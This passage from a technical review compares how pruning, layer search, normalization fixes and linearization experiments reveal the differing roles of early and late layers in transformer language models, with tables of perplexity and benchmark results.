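| Llama-2-7B | 5.12 | 74.26 | 30.38 | 28.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.57 | 45.36 | 20.70 | 14.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.12 | 10.56 | 8.52 | 7.83 | 0.30 |

These effects are huge, but most of the models are close to ruined. Even with AlphaPruning, Llama-2-7B's loss is 1.73 nats higher than before pruning. The gain is also smaller with SparseGPT, a better method of choosing which weights to remove, at 0.36 nats for Llama-2-7B. At 60 percent sparsity with Wanda, AlphaPruning gained 0.21 nats on Llama 3 and 0.09 on Mistral-7B.

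Whether unequal sparsity helps depends on how the layers are scored. When Lu and colleagues scored the layers of Llama-7B by their largest eigenvalue instead of the shape of the eigenvalue distribution's tail, perplexity at 70 percent sparsity rose to 247, almost three times the result with uniform sparsity.

Most of the advantage of pruning some layers more than others disappears at 50 percent sparsity. Askari and colleagues measured accuracy on seven tests and averaged it over magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT.

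| Rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58.52 | 44.44 |
| OWL | 58.30 | 42.63 |
| AlphaPruning | 58.43 | 45.45 |
| LayerIF | 58.81 | 45.62 |

OWL did worse than uniform pruning on both models, and AlphaPruning did worse on one. LayerIF did better on both, by 0.3 and 1.2 points. In another comparison, across several sparsity levels, LayerIF averaged 62.84 and uniform pruning 62.58. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but hardly matters in practice.

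PALS is an exception, but it shows a large gain at 50 percent sparsity on only one model. Jamshidi and Shvets report that perplexity on Llama-2-7B fell from 12.92 with uniform Wanda to 10.96 with PALS, a drop of 0.16 nats in loss. On Llama-3-8B it fell from 10.48 to 10.45, and on Mistral-7B it stayed at 6.31. They suggest that computation is spread more evenly across the layers of newer models, perhaps because of longer training, but they could not separate the effect of training from differences in architecture.

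The Llama-2 result warrants caution. The baseline looks weak, because Lu and colleagues got a perplexity of 12.64 from Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned Llama of the same size, after removing 60 percent of its weights with uniform Wanda. The repeated runs of PALS and its baseline differed only in how they broke ties between weights with equal scores, so standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.40 points are surprisingly large. PALS also does not restore the average sparsity after clipping, so its overall sparsity may not exactly match the baseline's. The paper does not compare PALS with OWL or AlphaPruning.

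In its experiment with wider limits, perplexity rose as the sparsities were allowed to vary more. It was 12.37 with a range of 40 to 60 percent, 31.58 with a range of 30 to 70 percent, and 67.21 with no limits, where the sparsities ran from 12 to 88 percent. Jamshidi and Shvets attribute this to bottlenecks, since every token passes through every layer and the lightly pruned layers cannot make up for a badly damaged one.

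The rules also differ in which layers they spare. AlphaPruning prunes the early layers of Llama-7B least because they have the heaviest tails, while PALS prunes the middle layers most in all three of its models. Lu and colleagues also found that reversing their own AlphaPruning rule, so that heavy-tailed layers were compressed more, worked better on Llama-7B for low-rank approximation, which compresses a matrix by discarding its smallest eigenvalues. A layer that is a poor place to delete individual weights can therefore be a good place to reduce rank, so it is risky to treat either result as a measure of how much capacity the layer should have had.

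### From layer gain to allocation

The rules so far turn scores into sparsities by a formula that somebody chose because it seemed reasonable. Amaefuna and colleagues derive the conversion from an explicit optimization problem. Their score starts from a quadratic model of how the loss changes when a small update $d$ changes only layer $\ell$:

$$Q_\ell(d) = g_\ell^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top \tilde H_\ell\, d, \qquad \tilde H_\ell = H_\ell + \tau I.$$

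Here $g_\ell$ is the gradient for the layer's weights and $H_\ell$ describes the curvature. Adding $\tau$ times the identity matrix makes the curvature positive in every direction, so that the model has a minimum. The minimum is at $d = -\tilde H_\ell^{-1} g_\ell$, and the predicted fall in loss is half of

$$\zeta_\ell^2 = g_\ell^\top \tilde H_\ell^{-1} g_\ell,$$

which the paper calls the layer gain. Curvature can reverse a ranking by gradient. With a single weight, a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 8 predict a fall of 0.25, while a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.5 predict a fall of 1.

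Dividing each gain by the sum of all the gains gives shares $q_\ell$ that add up to one. To add capacity $e_\ell$ at a cost of $c_\ell$ per unit, with a total budget $B$, Amaefuna and colleagues solve

$$\min_{e_\ell \ge 0} \sum_\ell \left[\alpha c_\ell e_\ell - \gamma q_\ell^\beta \log(1 + e_\ell)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\ell c_\ell e_\ell \le B.$$

The first term charges for capacity and the second rewards it, with diminishing returns. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ weigh cost against benefit, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the allocation favours high-scoring layers. Setting marginal benefit equal to marginal cost gives

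$$e_\ell = \max\left\{\frac{\gamma q_\ell^\beta}{(\alpha + \mu)\,c_\ell} - 1,\; 0\right\},$$

where $\mu$ is zero if the budget is large enough and otherwise rises until the total cost equals $B$. Take three layers with equal costs, $\beta = 1$ and shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the budget binds at 4 units, the layers get 2.5, 1.1 and 0.4. If it binds at 1 unit, they get 0.875, 0.125 and nothing.

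For pruning, the paper assumes that damage grows with the square of the sparsity and in proportion to $q_\ell^\kappa$. It minimizes the model's size plus this damage, subject to a minimum number of removed weights:

$$\min_{0 \le s_\ell \le s_{\max}} \sum_\ell \left[b\,n_\ell(1 - s_\ell) + \eta\, q_\ell^\kappa s_\ell^2\right], \qquad s_\ell = \text{clip}\left(\frac{(b + \mu)\,n_\ell}{2\eta\, q_\ell^\kappa},\; 0,\; s_{\max}\right).$$

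The constant $b$ is the number of bits per weight, $\eta$ sets how much the damage counts, and $\mu$ now rises until pruning meets the target. With equal layers and $\kappa = 1$, sparsity is inversely proportional to the score. The three layers in the example would get sparsities of 29, 48 and 73 percent, which average 50 percent.

The weak point is the link between a layer's gain and the damage done by pruning it. The gain predicts how far the loss would fall if training adjusted the layer's weights, while the damage is how far the loss would rise if those weights were removed. A layer that has finished learning has almost no gradient, and so almost no gain, even if the model cannot work without it. Amaefuna and colleagues describe the link as a design choice.

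An experiment in *PALS* suggests this danger is real. Jamshidi and Shvets pruned Llama-2-7B uniformly and got a perplexity of 12.92. Random layer sparsities between 45 and 55 percent gave 24.37, allocating sparsity by the size of each layer's gradient gave 47.32, and multiplying the gradients by the weights gave 38.61. They offer two possible explanations: a small gradient may mean a layer has converged, and a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while pruning removes half the weights. Accounting for curvature might correct some of this. These were single runs, and they did not test the layer gain.

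Amaefuna and colleagues also did not test the gain itself on a language model. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so they used LayerIF scores in their formulas instead. On an eight-layer network small enough for a direct calculation, the rank correlation between LayerIF-style scores and the true gain ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, depending on $\tau$.

With those substitute scores, the pruning formula came within 0.2 accuracy points of LayerIF's own conversion on Mistral-7B. The test could hardly have shown a difference, because each layer's sparsity was capped at 51 percent. Under that cap, the sparsities in the three-layer example become 48, 51 and 51 percent. On Gemma-7B, where the cap was 55 percent, the formula scored 49.5 with Wanda and 49.2 with SparseGPT, compared with 52.3 and 50.8 for LayerIF. The paper has no uniform baseline for pruning, but Askari and colleagues report 51.2 and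 49.9 for uniform pruning of the same model, so the formula probably did worse than uniform pruning.

Amaefuna and colleagues also used their other formula to allocate small trainable modules across the layers of Mistral-7B before fine-tuning. Average accuracy on five tasks was 83.1 or 84.1, depending on which influence scores they used, compared with 83.5 when every layer got five modules.

### Searching for a different design for each layer

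NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) measures many possible versions of each layer instead of giving each layer a single score. The paper applies this method to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each layer had six options for attention, including fewer keys and values, a single linear map, or no attention. It had nine options for the MLP, from full width down to 10 percent, plus a linear map or no MLP. This gives 54 combinations per layer and about $10^{138}$ possible models.

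The search has four steps:

1. Train each alternative part to reproduce the output of the original part, using the original model's activations as input.
2. Put each alternative into the otherwise unchanged model and measure how far the model's predictions move.
3. Choose one version of every layer so that the sum of these scores is as small as possible within limits on memory and speed.
4. Train the assembled model as a whole to imitate the original.

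The result, Nemotron-51B, processes text up to 2.17 times as fast as the original. Layers 0 to 15 lost both attention and MLP computation, layers 16 to 42 stayed whole, and layers 45 to 70 lost mainly attention. When Bercovich and colleagues varied the speed requirement, the search removed attention completely from some layers even when the requirement was loose, but it never removed a whole MLP. The table shows how much quality the model lost.

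| Test | Llama-3.1-70B | Nemotron-51B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 81.66 | 80.20 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.04 | 91.43 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 75.85 | 73.84 |
| XLSum (summaries) | 33.86 | 31.61 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.93 | 8.99 |

The heavy cuts to attention in the upper layers agree with the removal experiments on other models. The cuts in the first 16 layers are more surprising, since deleting early layers usually badly damages a model. But Puzzle can also make a layer thinner, and a layer that contributes a lot overall may still lose little when thinned. The cuts also depend on the speed requirement, because the search favours whatever saves the most time and memory on a particular chip.

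Bercovich and colleagues did not build a uniform model with the same speed and the same training, so the experiment does not show how much of the success comes from treating layers differently. The nearest comparison is a simpler search that first divides the time and memory budget equally among the layers and passes on what each leaves unused. Before the final training step, the model from this search scored 70.7 on MMLU and Puzzle's scored 78.4. A result that favors uniform pruning comes from miniPuzzle, a variant that gives all layers the same design. It cut a different NVIDIA model from 56 to 47 billion parameters and kept 99.94 percent of its accuracy, though this was a much milder cut than Puzzle's.

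The best allocation also depends on the goal. On a smaller Llama model, Bercovich and colleagues scored the alternatives by accuracy on half of the MMLU subjects instead of by the change in predictions. Accuracy on the other half rose from 64.9 to 66.2, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.06 to 7.57.

Later NVIDIA models repeat much of the pattern. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes models with 49 and 253 billion parameters, for which removing attention and narrowing MLPs were the most effective changes. Removing attention leaves several MLPs in a row, and *FFN Fusion* (2025) merges these into fewer, wider MLPs that can run in parallel. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* keeps its attention layers unchanged because they already used little memory. Its Mamba layers, a recurrent alternative to attention, are pruned uniformly because of limits in the software that runs the model.

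### Why early errors compound

When pruning changes a layer's output, the error enters the residual stream and every later layer works on a slightly wrong input. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the error that layer $\ell$ adds, and let the matrix $J_m$ describe how the output of layer $m$ responds to a small change in its input. To a first approximation, the error at the top of the model is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1})\cdots(I + J_{\ell+1})\,\varepsilon_\ell.$$

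An error in an early layer passes through every layer above it and can grow along the way, which is a reason to prune early layers gently. If each layer of a 32-layer model enlarged incoming errors by 2 percent, an error from the first layer would be 1.85 times its original size at the top. Bercovich and colleagues describe the same problem in Puzzle, where each replacement part is trained on the original model's activations and so is never trained to handle errors from the parts below it.

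But errors need not grow. Later layers may be unaffected by them or partly correct them, and an error of fixed size matters less as the norm of the residual stream grows. Puzzle's scores partly account for this because they measure each replacement's effect at the model's output, after the error has passed through all the later layers. The scores still favoured thinning many early layers, but they don't capture how the errors of several replacements interact.

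A model trained from scratch has no original activations to depart from, and its later layers learn from whatever the early layers produce, however narrow those are. Compounding error is therefore not a reason to make its early layers wide, though a narrow early layer might still lose information that the model needs.

Even a little retraining removes much of the benefit of unequal pruning. After SparseGPT had removed 70 percent of Llama-7B's weights, AlphaPruning was 0.35 nats better than uniform pruning. Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 30,000 samples of web text, training only small matrices added to the attention parts, and the difference fell to 0.02 nats. By this measure, more than nine-tenths of the advantage disappeared, although they say that it does not diminish after fine-tuning.

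Some allocations still perform poorly after retraining. Bercovich and colleagues also built a model from parts picked at random from Puzzle's library, under the same speed requirement as Nemotron-51B. After both models were trained on 10 billion tokens, the random one scored 66.0 on MMLU and Nemotron-51B scored 79.7.

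## Are later layers weak by nature or because of how they are trained?

Removing later layers may harm models so little because predicting text requires less processing there, or because ordinary training fails to make good use of them. If training is the cause, a designer should try to fix it before making the later layers smaller.

### What later layers add

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured what each layer contributes in trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Their main subject was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and most of the measurements use only ten GSM8K problems. They took each layer's update, the vector that its attention and MLP together add to the residual stream, and compared its length with the length of the stream:

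$$\frac{\lVert x_\ell - x_{\ell-1}\rVert}{\lVert x_{\ell-1}\rVert}.$$

This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention, which fits the pruning results.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value suggests that it erases what is already there, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens it. After a short stretch of positive values near the bottom, layers in the first half of the model mostly erased existing content. The sign changed abruptly near the middle, and layers in the second half mostly strengthened existing content. This reading is approximate, because an update that strengthens one feature and writes another also gets a positive value.

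Bayat and colleagues made a similar measurement on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and looked at the MLP outputs separately. Excluding the first and last layers, they found the similarity was low in the early-middle layers and rose through the second half. Its correlation with layer index ranged across models from 0.49 to 0.71 for the MLPs and from 0.27 to 0.71 for whole layers. They conclude that later MLPs have unnecessary hidden units, and give this as the reason early-heavy models trained better in their experiments.

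The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. A correlation of 0.71 means that layer index accounts for about half the variation in alignment, but it does not show how strong the alignment is. Even an update with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the stream has a component at right angles to it that is 87 percent as long as the update. A layer may also need many hidden units to compute which existing features to strengthen for each token.

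### Current and future tokens

Csordás and colleagues tested which layers build on each other by running each prompt twice, skipping one layer the second time, and measuring how much the updates of the layers above it changed. Those updates changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second. Yet skipping a second-half layer altered the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping a first-half one. The later layers therefore matter for the prediction, but they seem to work largely independently of one another.

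A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers information that later tokens can use, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token. They checked this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to the residual stream after each layer. The intermediate predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the other measurements changed.

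Some of this contrast comes from the architecture. A layer's output for one token can affect later tokens only through attention in higher layers, and a layer near the top has few layers above it. But layer 41 of 80 still has 39 layers above it, so the architecture does not explain why the influence falls off at the middle.

Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful for a model to use half its layers to refine probabilities, since most uses depend only on the few most likely tokens. But this refinement helps lower the training loss, which is an average over these current-token predictions. A layer can therefore be worth its parameters even if it does nothing for future tokens. Their result is a reason for caution about shrinking later layers if the aim is a lower loss.

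The argument that later layers are wasted is easier to make for reasoning tasks. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's influence on future tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of steps needed to answer a factual question. The models seem to use the same depth for easy and hard problems.

Deeper models do not seem to use their extra layers for new kinds of computation either. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. If the larger model computed something new in its extra layers, the smaller model's vectors should predict those layers badly. The best match for each layer was usually the one at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more, smaller steps. This evidence comes from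 only one pair of models.

Layers that each make only a small change can still be useful. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores among 132 base models, even after they controlled for layer width and MLP width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests that similar layers reduce error by averaging, as an ensemble of models does. If so, removing one layer would do little harm even though the layers together reduce error.

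Unlike the other models, Qwen 3 32B used all its layers, and its early layers mattered less than its late ones. The early layers seemed to collect information independently until about layer 40, where the model began to combine information across tokens. Skipping its late layers still had little effect on future predictions. Like the others, this model is pre-norm and trained to predict text, so neither property alone makes later layers weak.

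### Why the residual stream dilutes later updates

The growth of the residual stream, which gives upper layers low Block Influence scores even before training, may also be what keeps them weak afterwards. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of this growth. Suppose that each layer $k$ adds a vector $u_k$ of length 1, and that the directions are random and independent. The cross terms then average to zero, and after $\ell$ layers

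$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} u_k \right\rVert^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \mathbb{E}\lVert u_k\rVert^2 = \ell.$$

After $\ell$ layers, the stream is about $\sqrt{\ell}$ long, so the next update is only $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ times as long as the stream. After 4 layers, an update at right angles to the stream turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 layers, the same update turns it by 7 degrees, and the layer's Block Influence falls from 0.11 to 0.008. To turn the stream by 27 degrees again, the update would have to be four times as long.

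Training could lengthen the later layers' updates by enlarging the weights that produce them. Csordás and colleagues point out that most training runs use weight decay, which counteracts this growth by pulling weights towards zero.

Alignment makes the stream grow faster. If every update has a cosine similarity of $\rho$ with the stream, the stream's length $r_\ell$ follows

$$r_{\ell+1}^2 = r_\ell^2 + 2\rho\, r_\ell + 1.$$

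With $\rho = 0$, the length after 80 layers is about 9. With $\rho = 0.3$, it is about 28, so an update of length 1 is less than 4 percent of the stream's length. Layers that strengthen existing features therefore make the updates from later layers smaller relative to the stream.

A longer stream also makes each layer less sensitive to its input. If $f$ is the attention or MLP, its output added to the stream has the derivative

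$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[x + f(\text{Norm}(x))\big] = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{Norm}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Normalization removes the length of $x$, so doubling that length halves the effect of a given change in $x$ on the input to $f$. As $x$ grows, the second term therefore shrinks and the layer approaches the identity map, which passes its input through unchanged. This would also explain why skipping one upper layer barely changes the next, so the small updates and apparent independence of later layers may have the same cause.

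Dilution does not explain the whole pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ falls fastest in the lowest layers and then levels off, going from 0.18 after 30 layers to only 0.14 after 50. Csordás and colleagues instead found a steady first half and a sharp drop in the middle. The model must have learned something that changes there.

Sun, Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of the normalization explanation in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalized. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. In the model with the original post-norm arrangement, removing early layers did little harm and the later layers mattered more. The two designs reach similar perplexities at this size, 26.73 and 26.95, so a model can predict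 text about equally well whether its early or later layers matter more.

This is good evidence that the task alone does not make later layers weak. However, the removal test was weak because it used ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which a pre-norm model almost twice as large scored only 40 percent after fine-tuning. Designers also cannot simply go back to post-norm, since post-norm models with 250 million or more parameters failed to train in the same study.

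Depth itself seems to weaken layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers in pre-norm models, from 12 to 32. As depth increased, the variance of the last layer's output grew and individual layers became less effective.

### Scaling the normalized inputs

Sun and colleagues propose a one-line repair, LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by the square root of its index:

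$$\text{Norm}_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\,\text{Norm}(x).$$

Layer 1 receives its input at full size and layer 16 at a quarter of it. In a model with 130 million parameters, this scaling kept the output variance of the deepest layers to about 25, compared with up to 175 under ordinary pre-norm. The table shows the perplexities Sun and colleagues report.

| Model | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With scaling | Gain (nats) |
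|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-130M | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 | 0.04 |
| Llama-250M | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 | 0.07 |
| Llama-350M | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 | 0.07 |
| Llama-1B | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 billion | 20.62 | 19.57 | 0.05 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50, but this model was trained on only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, which is far fewer than usual. In the 130-million-parameter model, the damage from removing layers was also more even across depth, and removing deep layers did more damage than before.

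The baseline in the table could be stronger. Scaled initialization, a common practice, starts training with smaller output weights in deeper models. With it, the two smallest Llama models reached perplexities of 26.04 and 20.98, which reduces the advantage of LayerNorm Scaling to 0.01 and 0.03 nats.

Other groups have found smaller gains or none. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) added the scaling to an 8-layer model, and the training loss fell from 3.247 to 3.235. A model this shallow has little dilution to correct. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer, using 200 billion tokens for a 360-million-parameter model and 400 billion tokens for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the scaling, the loss on held-out text went from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model and from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger. Their measurements of layer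 use are stronger evidence against the theory. With the scaling, both models had lower depth scores than ordinary ones, and their intermediate predictions settled at an earlier layer.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) found that LayerNorm Scaling does poorly in very deep models, where it should help most. In the paper's main comparison, models with the scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. LayerNorm Scaling still broke down with depth in a separate comparison that gave each method its own best learning rate.

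These results may arise because dividing a later layer's input by $\sqrt{\ell}$ also shrinks its update. Suppose again that updates start at length 1 and shrink in proportion to their inputs. Layer 64 then adds a vector of length 0.125 to a stream of length 2.2, a ratio of 0.06, compared with 0.13 without the scaling. The scaling slows the stream's growth but shrinks the later updates even more, so at the start of training the later layers contribute less than they would without it.

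Sun and colleagues argue that the benefit comes during training, because slower growth keeps deep layers from turning into identity maps. Their mathematics does not establish this. They bound the sensitivity of the model's output to its first layer's input by a product over layers, and regard a bound that stays constant with depth as the sign of idle layers. For the scaled model, each factor in the product is

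$$1 + \frac{A}{\ell\,\sigma_\ell} + \frac{B}{\ell^2\sigma_\ell^2},$$

where $\sigma_\ell^2$ is the variance of the stream and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The paper also derives that $\sigma_\ell^2$ grows at least in proportion to $\ell$. The factors then approach 1 so quickly that the product stays below a constant here too.

Besides changing the growth of the stream, LayerNorm Scaling divides both queries and keys in attention by $\sqrt{\ell}$. Before the weights adapt, the scores that compare tokens in layer 16 are therefore a sixteenth of their usual size, and attention is spread more evenly. When Sun and colleagues instead applied the factor to the outputs of attention and MLPs, perplexity at 130 million parameters fell only to 26.53, about a fifth of the improvement from LayerNorm Scaling. LayerNorm Scaling lowers the loss in some settings, but this may not be because it strengthens later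 layers.

### Changing how the model trains

Models that grow during training provide better evidence that training determines how depth is used. Kapl and colleagues started with 4 layers and repeatedly inserted 4 more in the middle, copied from existing layers, until the model reached full depth. Their larger model ended up with the same 24 equal pre-norm layers as an ordinary one. They used a known procedure, MIDAS, and their own variant, LIDAS, which copies different layers. The table compares the 1.7-billion-parameter models.

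| Training method | Held-out loss | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

The primitives are small synthetic tasks, such as copying words or looking up the value of a variable. On one of them, the ordinary model was near its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more than the ordinary one. Training the grown models took about 23 percent less computation, because they were shallow for much of their training.

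So an unchanged architecture can come to rely much more on its later layers. This extra reliance did not lower the loss, so comparing these models by loss alone would not have revealed the difference. The advantage appeared on reasoning tasks, and some of it was temporary. After further training on mathematical text, LIDAS's lead over the ordinary model on word problems fell from 4.8 points to 1.3, although its lead on the primitives remained about 10 points.

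The training objective may matter too. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic, some to predict both the questions and the answers, others only the answers. The models trained only on answers used more of their layers when working out an answer. Csordás and colleagues suggest that predicting questions takes up capacity because the model has to represent its uncertainty about the next token, which is often unpredictable. They inspected only four examples by hand, so this is tentative evidence. When they fine-tuned an already trained Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic, its use of depth hardly changed.

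If later layers are weak because they learn too slowly, faster learning might strengthen them. He, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, gave each weight matrix its own learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts weights. They used the heavy-tail exponent $\alpha$ from AlphaPruning as a sign of how well a matrix has learned. With $\eta$ as the ordinary rate and $s$ as the largest allowed multiple, usually 5, matrix $i$ gets

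$$\eta_i = \eta\left[1 + (s-1)\,\frac{\alpha_i - \alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}}\right].$$

The rule gives a higher learning rate to a matrix with a lighter tail, and so a higher $\alpha$. In a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it raised average accuracy on seven commonsense tests from 47.09 to 49.02 percent and lowered perplexity from 9.77 to 9.59, a drop in loss of 0.02 nats. Reversing the rule raised perplexity to 15.64, while assigning the rates at random gave 9.82.

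Most of the gain disappeared with longer training. After 100 billion tokens, accuracy was 51.86 percent with the method and 51.16 percent without it, and perplexity was 8.67 rather than 8.70, a difference of less than 0.004 nats. That looks more like faster learning than a better final model. The method also provides little evidence about depth, because it gave high rates mainly to MLPs and to the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and low rates to attention. It shows that uniform training settings can hold back some parts of a model, but not that those parts are the later layers.

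### Would smaller later layers fix only the symptom?

If ordinary training leaves later layers underused, moving their parameters to earlier layers may well lower the loss under that same training method. But the later layers would then have less capacity to use even if training improved. The available evidence suggests that this is more of a practical concern for reasoning than for loss. Of the methods discussed here, only growth clearly increased the use of later layers, and it did not change the loss. An early-heavy model could therefore match or beat a uniform one on loss but lack capacity that a grown model would have used for reasoning.

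None of these studies combines repaired normalization with layers of unequal capacity. Kapl and colleagues came closest by combining LayerNorm Scaling with growth, but all their layers had equal capacity. On word problems, the combination scored 17.3 at 1.7 billion parameters, lower than growth alone. Bayat and colleagues compared early-heavy models with uniform ones but didn't change the training method.

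A test needs to train a uniform model and an early-heavy model on the same budget, first with ordinary training and then again from scratch with a fix meant to make later layers more useful. If the early-heavy model loses its advantage with the fix, its profile was compensating for a training fault. If it keeps the advantage, later layers probably need less capacity for some other reason. LayerNorm Scaling would be a poor fix to test because it did not reliably increase the use of later layers. Growing the model by copying layers is a better candidate, but each copy starts at the width of its original, so the early-heavy model would need a way to narrow or widen the copies as it grows.

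## How much of its nonlinearity does each layer use?

Unlike deleting an MLP, replacing it with a linear surrogate removes only what a single affine map cannot reproduce. The resulting rise in perplexity, called the linearization cost, therefore measures how much the model relies on the MLP's nonlinearity. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh measured it in six models, found it very low in many middle layers, and proposed moving MLP capacity from the middle of the model to its first and last layers.

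### Fitting a linear surrogate

Balogh ran 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model and recorded two vectors per token at each layer: $x_i$, which enters the MLP after normalization, and $y_i$, which comes out. The surrogate is the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W x_i + b - y_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

This is ridge regression. The first term is the squared error, and the second keeps the weights from growing very large in directions where the inputs barely vary. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and outputs with their means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ subtracted, the exact solution is

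$$W = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - W\bar{x}.$$

The surrogate then replaces one MLP, with the rest of the model unchanged, and the linearization cost is the resulting rise in perplexity on other Wikipedia text.

Training a linear surrogate step by step, instead of solving for it exactly, can make an MLP look much more nonlinear than it is. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) trained a linear map for layer 1 of GPT-2 (counting from 0). After 3,000 steps, it explained about 25 percent of the variance in the MLP's output, while the exact solution explained 95 percent.

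A good linear fit is also less surprising than it sounds. For example, a hidden unit might pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If its inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, half fall on each side of the bend, but the best straight line still explains 80 percent of the variance in its output.

### Linearization costs in six models

The table gives the rise in perplexity when a surrogate replaces a single MLP. Balogh tested all or nearly all layers in three of the models and only five or six layers in the others.

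| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer | Layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | Layer 8: 1.6% | Layer 23: 12.3% | No figure |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | Layer 5: 0.38% | Layer 31: 3.7% | 1.77% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | Layer 5: 8.6% | Layer 2: 117.9% | 16.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | Layer 12: 3.1% | Layer 6: 28.6% | 9.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | Layer 6: 7.4% | Layer 2: 31.7% | 27.1% |
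| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | Layer 10: 1.9% | Layer 0: 513.2% | 513.2% |

Linearizing any single MLP in GPT-2 Large barely hurts the model, raising loss by at most 0.036 nats. In Pythia-2.8B, linearizing any one of layers 7 to 15 raises perplexity by less than 4 percent, but linearizing layer 0 raises loss by 1.81 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about six.

Balogh writes that every model has middle layers with a penalty below 4 percent, but the lowest penalties among the layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B were about twice that. The paper also describes the first and last layers as the exceptions. That fits Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2 Medium, although the paper calls the penalty for layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium "catastrophic" without giving a number. It doesn't fit GPT-2 Large, where layer 0 has a low penalty and the fifth layer from the top has the highest. Nor does it fit the three smaller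 Pythia models, where the tested layer with the highest penalty was layer 2 or layer 6.

Pythia's attention and MLP both read the layer's input, whereas GPT-2's MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. Balogh suggests that Pythia's MLPs therefore have to do more nonlinear work of their own. This can't be the whole explanation, because llama-160m also runs attention before the MLP, and when Whipp linearized its layer 0, perplexity rose by 76 points from about 41.

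Balogh and Whipp both tested Pythia-160M, so their results can be compared directly. They nearly agree on layer 2, where Balogh's 117.9 percent increase in perplexity is about 53 points and Whipp measured 56. For layer 0, Balogh's increase is about 8 points and Whipp's is about 52. They used different amounts of text for the fit and probably different context lengths, but neither paper explains the gap. A single published figure for a layer may therefore be badly off, even when the method is nominally the same.

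### A good fit can still do damage

Measuring how well the surrogate fits is not a substitute for the perplexity test. Whipp measured both in three 12-layer models. The middle column shows how much of the variance in the MLP's output the surrogate explains on new tokens.

| Model and layer | Variance explained | Rise in perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 79% | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 95% | 1.1 |
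| GPT-2, layer 10 | 67% | 5.5 |
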